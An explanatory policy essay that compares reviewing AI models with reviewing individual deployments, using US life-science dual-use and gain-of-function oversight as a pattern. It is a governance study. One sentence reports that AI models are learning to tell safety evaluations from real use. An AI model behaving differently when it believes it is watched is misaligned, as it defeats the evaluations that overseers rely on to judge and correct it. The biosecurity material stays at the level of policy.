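# Reviewing uses or reviewing models: life-science dual-use committees as a pattern for governing general-purpose AI

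## What does it mean to review the use of an AI system and not the model?

A general-purpose AI model is a trained program that can do many kinds of tasks, such as drafting letters, writing software and answering medical questions, and that companies build into many different products. Those who want to govern such a model can review the model itself, deciding whether its developer may train it, run it internally or release it. Or they can review each use, deciding whether a particular hospital, bank or laboratory may use the model for a given purpose, and under what conditions. Research institutions have long reviewed risky biology case by case. Their committees look at proposed experiments that someone could use to cause harm, and can demand changes before the work goes ahead. The same arrangement may or may not work for AI.

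### Models, systems and the people who run them

A model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are set by training on data. A system is the product built around the model. It includes the interface, the data pipelines and the guardrails, according to the International Center for Law & Economics in *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble*. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* calls this distinction, as European law draws it, somewhat artificial. It still matters because the same weights can be used in both a harmless system and a dangerous one.

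The developer is the organisation that trains the model, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to a particular use. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, defines a deployer as anyone using an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A deployment is one deployer's use of one model for one purpose, with its own users, tools and safeguards. A hospital that uses the same model for discharge letters and for sorting patients has two deployments.

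A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models that qualify change as the field advances. Toner and Fist, summarising a series of expert workshops, warn that some proposals apply the term to any model above a set level of risk, a definition that would eventually include models far behind the state of the art.

Model-level gating decides once, for all later uses, whether a developer may train, use internally or release a model. A threshold of computing power or dangerous ability usually triggers it. Use-specific review decides, for each deployment, whether it may go ahead and under what conditions. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, treat the choice between regulating models and regulating uses as central to frontier AI policy, although they would rather regulate the company as a whole. Perault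 (2025), writing for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, an interested party, argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* for regulating uses, on the grounds that governments have long regulated technology by what people do with it and that no single law governs how computers are built.

### One model, three uses

Suppose a developer sells access to one frontier model and three customers want it. A pharmacy chain would use it to translate medicine leaflets, a hospital to sort arriving emergency patients by urgency (triage), and a virology laboratory to plan experiments and work out why they fail.

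Model-level review comes before all three. The developer's safety staff or a government evaluator tests for the worst that anyone could do with the model, then makes a single decision about it without needing to know about the pharmacy. If they reject the model, the pharmacy can't use it for translation either. Use-specific review comes later, before each deployment starts. A hospital committee, the developer vetting its customers, or a public regulator could do it.

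The leaflets look like an easy case, and the evidence mostly supports that. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested four frontier models on translating 22 medical documents into eight languages, including Spanish and Haitian Creole. The results were then translated back into English and scored automatically for how much meaning survived, with 1 as a perfect match. Every model averaged above 0.92, and professional translations scored between 0.92 and 0.94. But a high average can hide a wrong dose, and although the study found no significant difference between common and rarer languages, it did not establish that the models translate both equally well. A reviewer would therefore ask which languages the chain needs and who reads the text before it reaches a patient. The US health regulation *Meaningful access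 for individuals with limited English proficiency* (eCFR) already requires covered providers to have a qualified human translator review machine translations where accuracy is essential.

The Emergency Severity Index, a common triage scale, runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, the completed records of 425 emergency patients. The models agreed fairly well with the recorded urgency, scoring 0.592 to 0.701 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement fell when the models instead received nurse–patient conversations a piece at a time, as happens in real triage. On 50 conversations in which each model could choose when to decide, the models settled on whatever the patient complained of first, and the best scored 0.295. Three expert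 clinicians working from the same conversations each scored 0.887 or more.

Those 50 conversations were simulated, and newer models may do better. Still, a hospital that saw only the results on completed records would have bought the tool with some confidence. A gate could in principle include a test of live triage, but its designers would have to think of that test and of a similar one for every other line of work.

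A hospital reviewer would have more to check. In *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash put 1.6% of patients in the most urgent category when the true share was 16.8%. All five models in that study also changed their ratings of some patients when the researchers altered only the patient's gender. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 12.0% of the time and Nemotron-3-Super 43.8%. The reviewer could require a nurse to check everyone whom the model places in the two least urgent categories. That would be safer than checking only the cases in which the model reports low confidence, because a model can rate a gravely ill patient as non-urgent with no drop in its reported confidence (*ELICITED*, 2026).

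*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) explains why such conditions are easier to write for a use. Deployers work in defined settings, so a regulator can set a maximum error rate and check it against real data, whereas "safe enough" is extremely hard to define for a model. The AI Act sorts the two medical cases in much the same way. In the examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services*, AI that prioritises emergency patients is high-risk, while AI that translates applications for public benefits falls under an exception for narrow procedural tasks. *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that a triage system may also count as a medical device, and that the high-risk duties begin in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those inside products. The Act classifies types of use in advance,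 whereas a full use-specific review would also consider the particular hospital, its nurses and its patients.

In the virology laboratory, a reviewer would ask which viruses the staff handle, who has an account, and whether the model only gives advice or can also run equipment. The reviewer would also ask what else the laboratory has, including other models. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer with a highly capable model that has no dangerous biological data and a weaker model that has some. Together the two models pose a risk that neither poses alone. A laboratory could assemble the same pair, and a review that examined each model separately would miss the risk.

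But the laboratory that submits to review is probably not the most dangerous one. Someone who wants to make a weapon will not apply for review, so only limits on the model, or on who can access it, could stop them. That is the best reason to review the model. Still, a model that does well in review may behave differently afterwards. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a summary of the international scientific assessment of that name, models are learning to tell safety evaluations from real use.

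| Use | What the gate would examine | What a use reviewer would examine | What a use reviewer could refuse or require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy leaflets | Nothing particular to translation | Languages, dosing instructions, checks before printing | Refuse a language with poor results; require a human translator |
| Emergency triage | General medical ability at most | Live conversations, missed urgent cases, differences by gender | Refuse automatic sorting; require a nurse's check |
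| Virology laboratory | Dangerous biological ability, strength of safeguards | Viruses, staff, connected tools and models | Refuse certain tasks or users; require records of all queries |

### Dual use, and why people look to biology

"Dual use" has two meanings. In export law, a dual-use item has both civil and military applications. In the life sciences, dual-use research of concern (DURC) is legitimate research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. The mere possibility of misuse is not enough. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, look for a potential for large-scale harm. They point out that kitchen knives figure in at least half of knife crimes, yet it would be very strange to hold the manufacturer responsible. The best-known case of DURC is a pair of 2012 studies that made H5N1 bird flu transmissible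 through the air between mammals. The scientists wanted to protect public health, and their critics thought they had created a new danger to it. Both could be right, because well-intended research can still be dangerous. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn’t Enough* (2026) argues that the concept of dual use shifts attention from intent toward responsibility and risk management.

AI raises the same difficulty. The knowledge of viruses that makes a model useful to a vaccine researcher may also make it useful to an attacker, and nobody can remove the harmful use without damaging the beneficial one. Nuclear energy poses a similar problem, but Grinbaum and Adomaitis find it a poorer match for AI than biology because uranium and plutonium are rare and closely monitored, while individuals can obtain or adapt a language model. Biology also has review committees that AI governance could copy. They examine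 particular projects, so a laboratory can keep using a technique even when one application of it needs restrictions.

### Grinbaum and Adomaitis's proposal

Grinbaum and Adomaitis, of the French research centre CEA-Saclay, proposed applying the DURC framework to large language models. They started from seven categories of worrying research that the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity drew up in 2007, and found a counterpart for each.

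| Biological category: research that... | Counterpart for language models |
|---|---|
| makes an agent or toxin more harmful | More persuasive disinformation, deepfakes, stronger cyberattacks |
| disrupts immunity or vaccination | Progress that outruns countermeasures such as watermarks and fact-checking |
| helps an agent resist treatment or evade detection | Unpredictable or undetectable behaviour with no robust means of control |
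| helps an agent survive or spread | Disguised malicious code or text, at a speed beyond human control |
| changes which hosts an agent can infect | Low costs that widen the range of attackers |
| makes a population more susceptible | Growing reliance on AI output and eroding trust in sources |
| creates a new agent or revives an extinct one | New abilities that lead to new kinds of harm |

Some of the rewritten descriptions are closer to metaphor than to translation. A bigger problem is their breadth. The biological list separates one project from another, and an ordinary experiment meets none of its seven descriptions, whereas the rewritten list describes language models in general. Grinbaum and Adomaitis accept this and conclude that research on generative AI can count as DURC, without distinguishing between projects. By that standard, the same model qualifies whether it is used for the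 leaflets or in the virology laboratory. A list this broad cannot serve as a trigger, the rule that decides which cases need review.

Their recommendations also focus more on the model than on its uses. They ask for standard benchmarks that measure how easily a model can be deliberately abused, and for "red-teaming", in which independent testers probe it for unintended harm. They want the results published alongside the model. They also want checks on training data, watermarks that software can detect but users do not notice, and filtering restrained enough to keep the language from becoming bland. The recommendations also call for norms that divide responsibility among developers, users and everyone between them.

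The framework is chiefly for research, and its recommendations are labelled that way, but its discussion of responsibility covers the whole chain, from the programmers through the companies that build on the model to the final user. The things it would classify and test are in the developer's hands, while deployers enter the discussion when it considers who is responsible for a harm. It does not recommend a committee to review individual deployments, which is the part of the biological arrangement that use-specific review would copy. *Thorny Roses*, by Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, also focuses on research, offering a definition of dual use for language technology and a checklist for researchers in the field.

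### Six tests for comparing the two approaches

The obvious way to compare the two approaches is to count the dangerous cases each one catches and weight them by severity, since missing one person who is making a weapon may do more harm than missing many mistranslated leaflets. Toner and Fist observe that many harms, including algorithmic discrimination, do not come mainly from the most advanced models, so a review limited to those models would miss them.

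Each approach also delays or blocks harmless cases. In the translation study by Anyaegbuna and colleagues, two of 704 translations failed because of content filtering, probably triggered by anatomical or disease terms. Such failures were rare, but they show that a general safeguard can obstruct a use that no reviewer would have stopped.

The cost of a rule has to include what developers, deployers and reviewers all spend, because moving paperwork from one group to another saves nothing. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, under which a business might have had to write an impact assessment just to advertise a job on social media. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz fears that regulating use means checking on "everyone's 'use' of everything", a view that Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* quotes and disputes.

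The speed of a review process depends on both how long a decision takes and how long it remains valid. The AI Act uses "substantial modification" to mean an unplanned change that affects a system's compliance or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. A hospital whose supplier keeps replacing the underlying model could therefore need frequent new reviews.

Accountability means that someone identifiable answers for the harm. Curl and Rozenshtein doubt that it is fair to blame a model's creators when one application out of hundreds fails. Reviewing each use would at least record who accepted which conditions. But Ball and Ramakrishnan note that users can rarely detect dangerous properties a model acquired in training, so a hospital may have to answer for something it had no way of finding.

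Some harms escape both model review and use review. If a foreign government steals a developer's algorithmic secret and builds its own model, reviewers have no release to forbid and no deployment to review. A thousand deployments of one model could also fail at the same time because they share a flaw, even though the model and each deployment had passed review.

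## How does a dual-use committee in the life sciences decide a case?

Suppose a virologist at an American university wants to find out which mutations would let H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals. The virologist plans to put candidate mutations into the virus and see whether infected ferrets, a common stand-in for people in influenza research, pass it on to other ferrets. To fund the work, the virologist applies for a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Several bodies review the experiment, each considering a different question, and no single one decides whether it goes ahead. The rules they apply have changed repeatedly since 2012.

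### Who looks at what

The institutional biosafety committee (IBC) tries to prevent accidents. For a dangerous influenza virus, it checks the containment, the staff's training and the plan for looking after anyone who falls ill. Its powers come from NIH's guidelines for work with engineered genetic material, which universities accept as a condition of NIH funding. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* requires a university to publish the minutes of IBC meetings held since June 2025 and to report significant accidents and violations to NIH within 30 days. If an accident in a high-containment laboratory might have exposed someone, the university must report it immediately.

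An IBC could approve the ferret experiment on all these grounds without considering what someone else might do with the results. Even if a laboratory contains a virus perfectly, it can still publish a list of mutations that others could misuse. A separate committee at the same university, the institutional review entity (IRE), reviews the risk of misuse.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, used to carry out the next review for work that might produce a pandemic virus. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) explains that this review sat above the funding agency to give it some independence, because an agency that wants to fund a proposal is not the ideal judge of whether the work is too dangerous. It was usually called P3CO review, after the 2017 guidance on "potential pandemic pathogen care and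 oversight". In July 2026 a new policy replaced that guidance and gave the task to one body for all agencies.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity only gives advice. In 2011 officials asked it what journals should do with two H5N1 studies much like this one, which were published the following year. It had no legal power to stop publication or demand changes. The board has influenced the rules more than individual cases. The definition that triggered P3CO review came from its 2016 report.

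### A list of agents and a list of effects

The government's first general policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC), issued in 2012, told funding agencies how to handle such work. A companion policy in 2014 told universities how to oversee it, using the same definitions. A project had to meet three conditions:

1. It used at least one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins.
2. Someone could reasonably anticipate that it would produce at least one of seven experimental effects, such as making an agent more harmful or more transmissible.
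3. It met the definition of DURC. On current understanding, one could reasonably expect it to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health and safety, crops and other plants, animals, the environment or materiel.

The ferret proposal meets all three criteria. H5N1 is on the list, airborne spread is one of the effects, and other people could learn from the results which mutations to make. The DURC label required the funding agency to weigh the risks and benefits and to review a plan for reducing the risks, but it did not itself forbid the work. If no plan was good enough, the agency could refuse funding.

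Epstein calls this policy broader and shallower than the H5N1 dispute required. It covered many agents and effects unrelated to pandemics, yet it held an experiment that might start a pandemic to no higher standard than one whose misuse would do far less damage. The list also set an arbitrary boundary. The same experiment with an unlisted strain of flu would not have met the first condition, and the review would have ended there.

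### Judging the virus that comes out of the experiment

HHS dealt with the pandemic problem separately. In 2013 it wrote a framework for H5N1 experiments, which it extended within months to H7N9, another bird flu. The framework was the first of the policies to combine a trigger, mandatory criteria and a review above the funding agency. The White House guidance of January 2017, which HHS put into practice that December, kept this structure but no longer depended on particular viruses.

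The 2017 trigger was work expected to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". A potential pandemic pathogen had to be both

- probably very easy to transmit, and probably able to spread far among people without anyone being able to control it; and
- probably very virulent, and so expected to make many people seriously ill or kill them.

A pathogen counted as enhanced if it resulted from increasing another pathogen's transmissibility, virulence or both. Viruses circulating in nature did not count, however dangerous. The definition applied to the resulting pathogen, so the starting point could be a virus that had never infected a human being. The wording misled some readers into thinking that the starting material already had to be a pandemic threat.

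H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, so a version that spread easily through the air would probably qualify. The virologist might reply that the mutations could make the virus milder, and that nobody can know before doing the experiment. Some researchers objected to the whole approach for this reason, arguing that if they could predict the result, they would not need the research. Epstein answers that a review before the work has to rely on a forecast, and that the only alternative to "reasonably anticipating" the result is to anticipate it unreasonably. That seems right, although it makes the decision depend heavily on the judgment of whoever makes the forecast.

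The White House guidance also exempted disease surveillance and the development and production of vaccines. The advisory board had listed these only as examples of work that would rarely need review, and had insisted that any study producing such a pathogen should be reviewed.

A proposal that met the trigger then had to satisfy eight principles:

1. Independent experts have found the project scientifically sound.
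2. Reviewers can reasonably judge the pathogen to be a credible source of a potential future human pandemic.
3. The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
4. No feasible and equally effective method would answer the same question at lower risk.
5. The investigator and the institution have shown that they can do the work safely and securely, and can respond quickly to accidents and security breaches.
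6. The researchers expect to communicate the results responsibly, within the law and the terms of the grant, so that others can benefit from them.
7. The funding arrangement allows the government and the institution to manage the risks and oversee the work throughout.
8. The project is ethically justifiable.

For the ferret experiment, the fourth would probably be the hardest. Reviewers could ask why the virologist can't learn enough by comparing H5N1 samples from infected birds and mammals, or by working with a weakened strain. NIH could not fund the project without approval from HHS, and it could still decline to fund the project if HHS approved.

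HHS softened the principles slightly when it adopted them. The White House text required projects to satisfy all eight, but HHS promised to "consider" them along with other relevant factors, which would let a reviewer trade one off against another. Epstein does not know whether the change affected any decisions, and it could have affected only a few, since HHS put just four proposals through the process in seven years.

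### The credible-source principle and its deletion

Epstein considers the second of the eight principles the most important. He calls it the "No Blue Sky" principle because it rules out pathogens that scientists invent out of the blue. Studying a virus that would never arise outside the laboratory does little to prepare anyone for a real outbreak, and such a virus would be most likely to cause an outbreak by escaping from the project that made it.

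The 2013 framework required that the virus could evolve naturally. The 2017 guidance loosened this to require only a "credible source" of a future pandemic, on the grounds that such a pandemic might not have a natural origin. The ferret proposal would probably have passed either version, since H5N1 already infects people occasionally and mutates constantly. A virus assembled from parts that would never combine in nature would have been much less likely to pass.

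In May 2024 the White House published a single policy to replace the DURC and P3CO rules, due to take effect a year later. It kept the other seven principles almost word for word but left this one out. Epstein finds the omission hard to explain. He accepts that it may make no practical difference, because the benefits must still justify the risks, and a virus that could not plausibly cause a pandemic offers little benefit to weigh against a large risk. But he worries that applicants can now argue that the basic knowledge they gain might one day prove valuable enough to justify any danger. He also fears that observers will suspect that some agency wanted the principle removed.

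The objection is strong, because a committee can weigh benefits against risks indefinitely, and nobody can prove that a piece of basic knowledge will never be useful. Deciding whether a virus is a credible pandemic threat also takes judgement, but virologists can bring evidence to the question, and the discussion ends if the answer is clearly no.

In other ways the 2024 policy was stricter. It covered pathogens likely to cause "moderate to severe" disease, not just highly virulent ones, and it removed the exemptions for surveillance and vaccines. It also finally defined "reasonably anticipated" to mean that relevant experts would expect the outcome with a non-trivial likelihood, which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Epstein noted that the trigger covered the modification of "any pathogen" and so missed a dangerous organism made from a harmless one. He suggested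 replacing "pathogen" with "microorganism".

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, an executive order required the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, but the replacement came more than ten months after that deadline. NIH's *Implementation Update* of 7 May announced that the order superseded NIH's implementation of the 2024 policy and that NIH would take no new applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether the older policies still governed the work that the 2024 policy would have covered.

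### The policy of July 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) no longer uses a list of agents. It covers any microorganism, infectious material or biologically derived toxin that can cause harm, and sorts research into classes.

| Class of research | Definition | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) | Seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and could have significant negative consequences for society | None |
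| Potential DGOF | Could potentially lead to one of those outcomes, with similar consequences | Only after a review body has made a recommendation |
| Work involving countries or entities of concern | Takes place in a country of concern, or abroad with an institution or individual of concern | None |
| Other risky international research | Could reasonably pose a threat, in a country with inadequate oversight | Only after an assessment of the threat and of the institution's oversight |

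The seven outcomes closely follow the advisory board's 2007 list, which Grinbaum and Adomaitis adapted for language models. The main addition is "mirror organisms", microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules of ordinary life. They are listed under making an agent more harmful.

The ferret experiment seeks to make H5N1 more transmissible, and the result could cause a pandemic, so on a plain reading it is DGOF and cannot receive federal funding. No committee weighs its benefits against its risks the way P3CO reviewers did. However, a footnote calls for weighing any contribution to medical countermeasures against the possible harm to society, which may give an applicant grounds to argue for funding.

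Suppose the virologist redesigns the project to compare how well natural H5N1 strains infect human airway tissue. The aim is no longer to enhance the virus, but the virus might still adapt to human cells while the laboratory grows it. The project would fall in the forbidden class if that counts as a "substantial risk" rather than only a potential one, but the policy does not define the term. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of such research, thinks the rules could be too lax or too strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute.

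If the virologist judges the new project to be potential DGOF, it moves through the following stages.

**At the university.** Before applying, the investigator decides which class the work belongs to and attests to the answer in writing, a step known as self-identification. Because the answer here is "potential DGOF", the investigator and the IRE together write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. The IRE is therefore not really an outside judge of that analysis. It must have at least five members with enough life-science expertise to judge such work, and none may have a conflict of interest. The policy encourages but does not require universities to add IBC members and local residents. A designated official then certifies that the application is accurate.

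NIH, the funding agency, checks the attestations for proposals it is considering funding and looks for cases that the investigators missed. The virologist and the IRE have to produce a full risk–benefit assessment and a plan for reducing the risks only after this check. The plan must change the experiment so that no DGOF research takes place, and add safeguards such as cybersecurity, limits on access to the laboratory and a warning to journal publishers before anyone submits a manuscript.

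NIH sends these documents to a single independent third-party review body that serves the whole government. Its members are to include officials and experts in fields from molecular biology to law enforcement and ethics. It should answer within 90 days of receiving the material "to the extent practicable". In a declared emergency, or where national security is at stake, officials can ask for a decision within 30 days. The 2024 policy would have let agencies suspend oversight altogether in an emergency, for a renewable period of 180 days.

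The review body makes a recommendation, and NIH decides. In the old P3CO review, a refusal by HHS was final, but the new policy does not specify whether an agency may fund a project against the body's advice. It also gives the body nothing like the eight principles. The body is to write its own criteria, which could restore the credible-source principle. The funding agencies set up the body, so its independence will depend a good deal on whom they choose.

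After the award, the IRE checks at least once a year that the virologist is following the plan. If the virus starts to behave in a way that may meet the DGOF definition, the virologist must stop at once and tell the university and NIH within 24 hours.

Most investigators will attest that their work is neither DGOF nor potential DGOF, and a wrong answer keeps a project from reaching the review body unless someone else notices. The U.S. Government policy therefore allows the body to audit up to 25% of these negative attestations at random each year. It sets no minimum, so the body could audit none and still comply.

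The penalties are heavy enough that even a modest audit might deter people. An agency can revoke current grants and bar an offender from federal life-science money for up to five years, and it may treat one scientist's violation as the employer's. Grant terms must also make compliance "material" to the government's payment decisions. That term comes from the federal law on false claims, and including it exposes a university to legal action if it certifies something untrue. A scientist can also lose funding for failing to recognise and report unexpected DGOF research, even if the mistake was honest.

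Purely computational work gets much lighter treatment. A laboratory may build and run software that designs new forms of biological agents without falling under the prohibition, unless an entity of concern takes part. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent and the result would be DGOF or potential DGOF. For the design stage, the White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor work that combines biology and AI. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy alludes to the risks of AI without banning its use in hazardous biology. The division makes practical sense because a design cannot infect anyone until somebody makes the agent. But the older DURC policies were also concerned with dangerous knowledge, which a computer file can contain.

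### What is in force in December 2026

The July policy replaced the 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 policies, and its ban on federal money for DGOF research stands. For the review of potential DGOF research, the policy's timetable gives agencies until 18 October 2026 to set up the third-party body and until 17 November to give universities guidance. However, a different passage allows 180 days for agency guidance, until 16 January 2027, which is also the deadline for universities to have their IREs in place.

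NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, keeps potential DGOF projects on hold until both the guidance and the review body exist. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, recorded neither as of 24 November. By then NIH had issued guidance on a related subject, requiring grant holders from July 2027 to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the national screening policy. The redesigned influenza project can be neither approved nor properly refused, because the old reviewers no longer have a policy to apply and the new ones do not appear to have started work.

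The pause predates the July policy. It dates from the executive order of May 2025 and a notice that June, recorded in the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025), in which NIH set out how it would terminate or suspend funding for DGOF research. According to the 虎嗅网 report, 40 projects that agencies suspended in 2025 remain suspended. About half of them are on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the 40 projects might not be potential DGOF under the July definition, but there is nobody yet to rule on them.

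### The draft biosafety policy and the IBCs

NIH is separately rewriting the rules for IBCs. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), published on 19 August, contains a draft biosafety policy to replace guidelines that go back nearly 50 years. A comparison by NIH (2026) sets out the main changes and uses NIH's risk groups, which run from 1 (the least dangerous agents) to 4 (the most dangerous).

| Matter | Current guidelines | August 2026 draft |
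|---|---|---|
| Scope | Engineered or synthetic genetic material | Biohazards generally, including unmodified human pathogens and toxins, but not modified plants |
| Who approves | The full committee | One member or a few, for certain lower-risk work |
| Lowering the containment level | NIH must agree every time | NIH must agree to initial requests for Risk Groups 3 and 4; the IBC decides for Risk Group 2 |
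| Accidents | Significant ones go to NIH | Only the more serious ones and rule violations go to NIH, but the university posts every report online |
| Standing with NIH | The university registers its IBC and updates the entry yearly | The university gives a written assurance, which needs NIH approval and lasts four years |

The change of scope would close a gap in the current guidelines, which cover the ferret experiment because the virologist engineers the mutations. If the virologist instead passed a natural virus from one ferret to the next until it adapted, the danger could be just as great, but only the draft would require an IBC to review the work.

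The draft also tries to free up committee time. For example, work with well-characterised cell lines would no longer need a full meeting, so the IBC could spend more time reviewing H5N1 work. None of the changes in NIH's comparison makes the IBC responsible for judging misuse, so the IRE would keep that job.

The draft would cover all relevant research at any institution that receives NIH money, whoever funds the project. It is not in force. Comments closed on 19 October, and Harvard Medical School still listed the draft as under consideration in late November. It would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version.

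### What happens without a federal grant

Much of this review process would no longer apply if a private foundation paid for the ferret experiment. In a 2022 law, Congress allowed the White House science office to issue a binding policy across government, but only for research with federal funding. Under the U.S. Government policy, a university that takes federal life-science money must also check its privately funded projects and report any DGOF or potential DGOF work once a year. A company that takes no federal money is only strongly encouraged to do the same, though failing to do so may count against future applications. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research would require further legislation.

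Under a Danish law passed in 2008, an organisation needs a government licence to hold or work with listed dangerous agents, whether or not it has public funding. The United States similarly regulates the possession of listed pathogens and toxins through its Federal Select Agent Program, which the July policy does not change. But permission to possess H5N1 is different from a judgement on a particular experiment with it, and in the United States that judgement still depends largely on who funds the work.

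## What did the committees catch, and what did they miss?

The committees and editors who screen biology for possible misuse rarely find any, and they have almost never stopped a project or a paper because of it. Supporters who say review hinders science very little and critics who say it doesn't work can both cite this record. Deciding between them would require a good estimate of how many dangerous projects there were to find, which nobody has.

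### Low rates at journals and funders

In 2003, 32 journal editors, most of them American, agreed to consider whether a paper's potential for harm outweighed its value, and to change or reject it if so. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) collects the figures that journals and funders had disclosed since then. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) describes two further exercises in which NIH researchers searched old paperwork for dual-use work.

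| Who screened | What they screened | Flagged | Rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology journals, after 2003 | 16,000 manuscripts | 3 | 0.019% (1 in 5,300) | Extra security review |
| Nature's publisher, 2005–2008 | 74,000 biological submissions | 28 | 0.038% (1 in 2,600) | None rejected for this reason |
| NIH researchers | 3,444 yearly progress summaries from 2009 | About 100 | 2.9% | First screening only |
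| NIH researchers | 734 registrations with NIH's IBC, 2004–2008 | About 12 | 1.6% | None confirmed on closer review |
| NIH, early 2012 | 381 external projects using high-consequence agents | 10 | 2.6% | Designated DURC |
| NIH, early 2012 | 404 in-house projects using such agents | 0 | 0% | None designated |

The Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, had flagged three applications for security scrutiny by the end of 2006, and judged that none was a concern on balance. Between 2009 and early 2014 it flagged two more, and rejected both because the science was not good enough. Rappert doesn't give the total number of applications Wellcome received, so the flagging rate can't be calculated. The Danish biosecurity centre told Rappert that it had not come across any publications of dual-use research of concern (DURC).

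The rates in the table measure different things. Most papers submitted to microbiology journals probably involve no especially dangerous organism, whereas the 2012 NIH count began with projects that did. The screening criteria also differed. The researchers who read the progress summaries looked for any dual-use potential, which much ordinary biology has. Those who read the IBC registrations looked for the narrower category of DURC, and they dropped all of their dozen or so candidates after a closer look. A high rate at first screening may only reflect a cautious reader.

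In the two NIH figures from 2012, all ten designations fell on external projects. If the external and in-house projects had been equally risky and reviewers had judged them alike, the chance of this would have been less than one in a thousand. NIH's own scientists may have been doing less risky work with the same agents. Or someone may have applied the definition differently, which would be more worrying, since it was supposed to be the same for everyone.

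More recent figures are harder to use. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *High Risk Research* (2026) that NIH supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year with the listed agents between December 2017 and June 2024. These annual figures can't be added up to get a total, because a project that runs for five years is counted in each of them. More importantly, the public does not know how many of the projects NIH designated as DURC, because HHS agencies report that number, along with the measures taken to reduce the risks, to a White House adviser but do not publish it. An outsider therefore can't calculate NIH's DURC rate for 2022, although it was possible for 2012.

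Officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told GAO that the FDA had not refused any pathogen research because of its risks. GAO recommended that HHS publish the outcomes of its reviews, including the steps taken to reduce risk, and HHS neither agreed nor disagreed. The Federal Select Agent Program already does something similar, publishing how many restricted experiments it reviewed each year and how many it approved or denied.

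Reviewers may examine a paper closely without flagging it. *Glutathionylation of Yersinia pestis LcrV and Its Effects on Plague Pathogenesis*, a study of the plague bacterium, was first analysed for dual-use concerns by the scientists who wrote it. A task force of the University of Chicago's IBC then reviewed their analysis, as did the funding agency, and both agreed that the findings were not DURC. A count of flagged research omits this paper, just as it omits papers that nobody considered.

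### Four proposals in seven years

HHS reviewed only a few proposals under P3CO, its process for research on enhanced pandemic pathogens. The first two had passed NIH's scientific peer review in 2013 and received funding, according to *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a page by ASPR, the HHS office that coordinated the reviews. In October 2014 the government paused its funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals, and the two projects' money went to other work under the same grants. HHS reviewed both projects in 2018 and approved them, with changes meant to increase the benefits and lower the risks. GAO reports that the reviewers found no safer way to answer the same questions.

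A third proposal, which arrived in 2019, combined work on enhanced pathogens with other work, and HHS funded only the other work. The fourth, in 2024, consisted mainly of work on enhanced pathogens, and HHS did not approve it.

None of the four went ahead as submitted. Reviewers changed two, cut one down and stopped one, a much stronger effect than anything in the journal figures. The four were presumably among the most alarming, so the same reviewers might not have changed a hundred others. But the trouble, if there was any, seems to have been in getting cases to the reviewers rather than in what the reviewers did with them. The 2014 pause had already singled out two of the four, so in seven years the P3CO trigger brought in only two new proposals. Epstein writes that people who had helped write the policy found the low number quite surprising.

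The count also leaves out proposals that changed before they reached HHS. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which funds most of this work within NIH, has a committee that checks funding proposals for possible pandemic pathogens. An applicant whose work needs HHS review can accept the review, change or remove the experiment in question, or submit a new proposal. Removing the experiment would have been a success for the system, even though HHS never reviewed it.

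One much-disputed grant shows how much depends on the decision to refer a project. NIH funded work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in which researchers built hybrid bat coronaviruses and tested them in mice that carried a human receptor. NIH decided that the 2014 pause did not cover the grant, and later that its renewal did not need P3CO review. It required the work to stop if any hybrid grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original virus. Epstein thinks NIH was within its rights because the trigger required so much judgement, and NIH has said that the viruses in the project were too different genetically to have produced the virus behind COVID-19. Many people outside NIH still thought a higher body should see the case, but it never became a fifth entry on the list.

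### What biosafety staff reported

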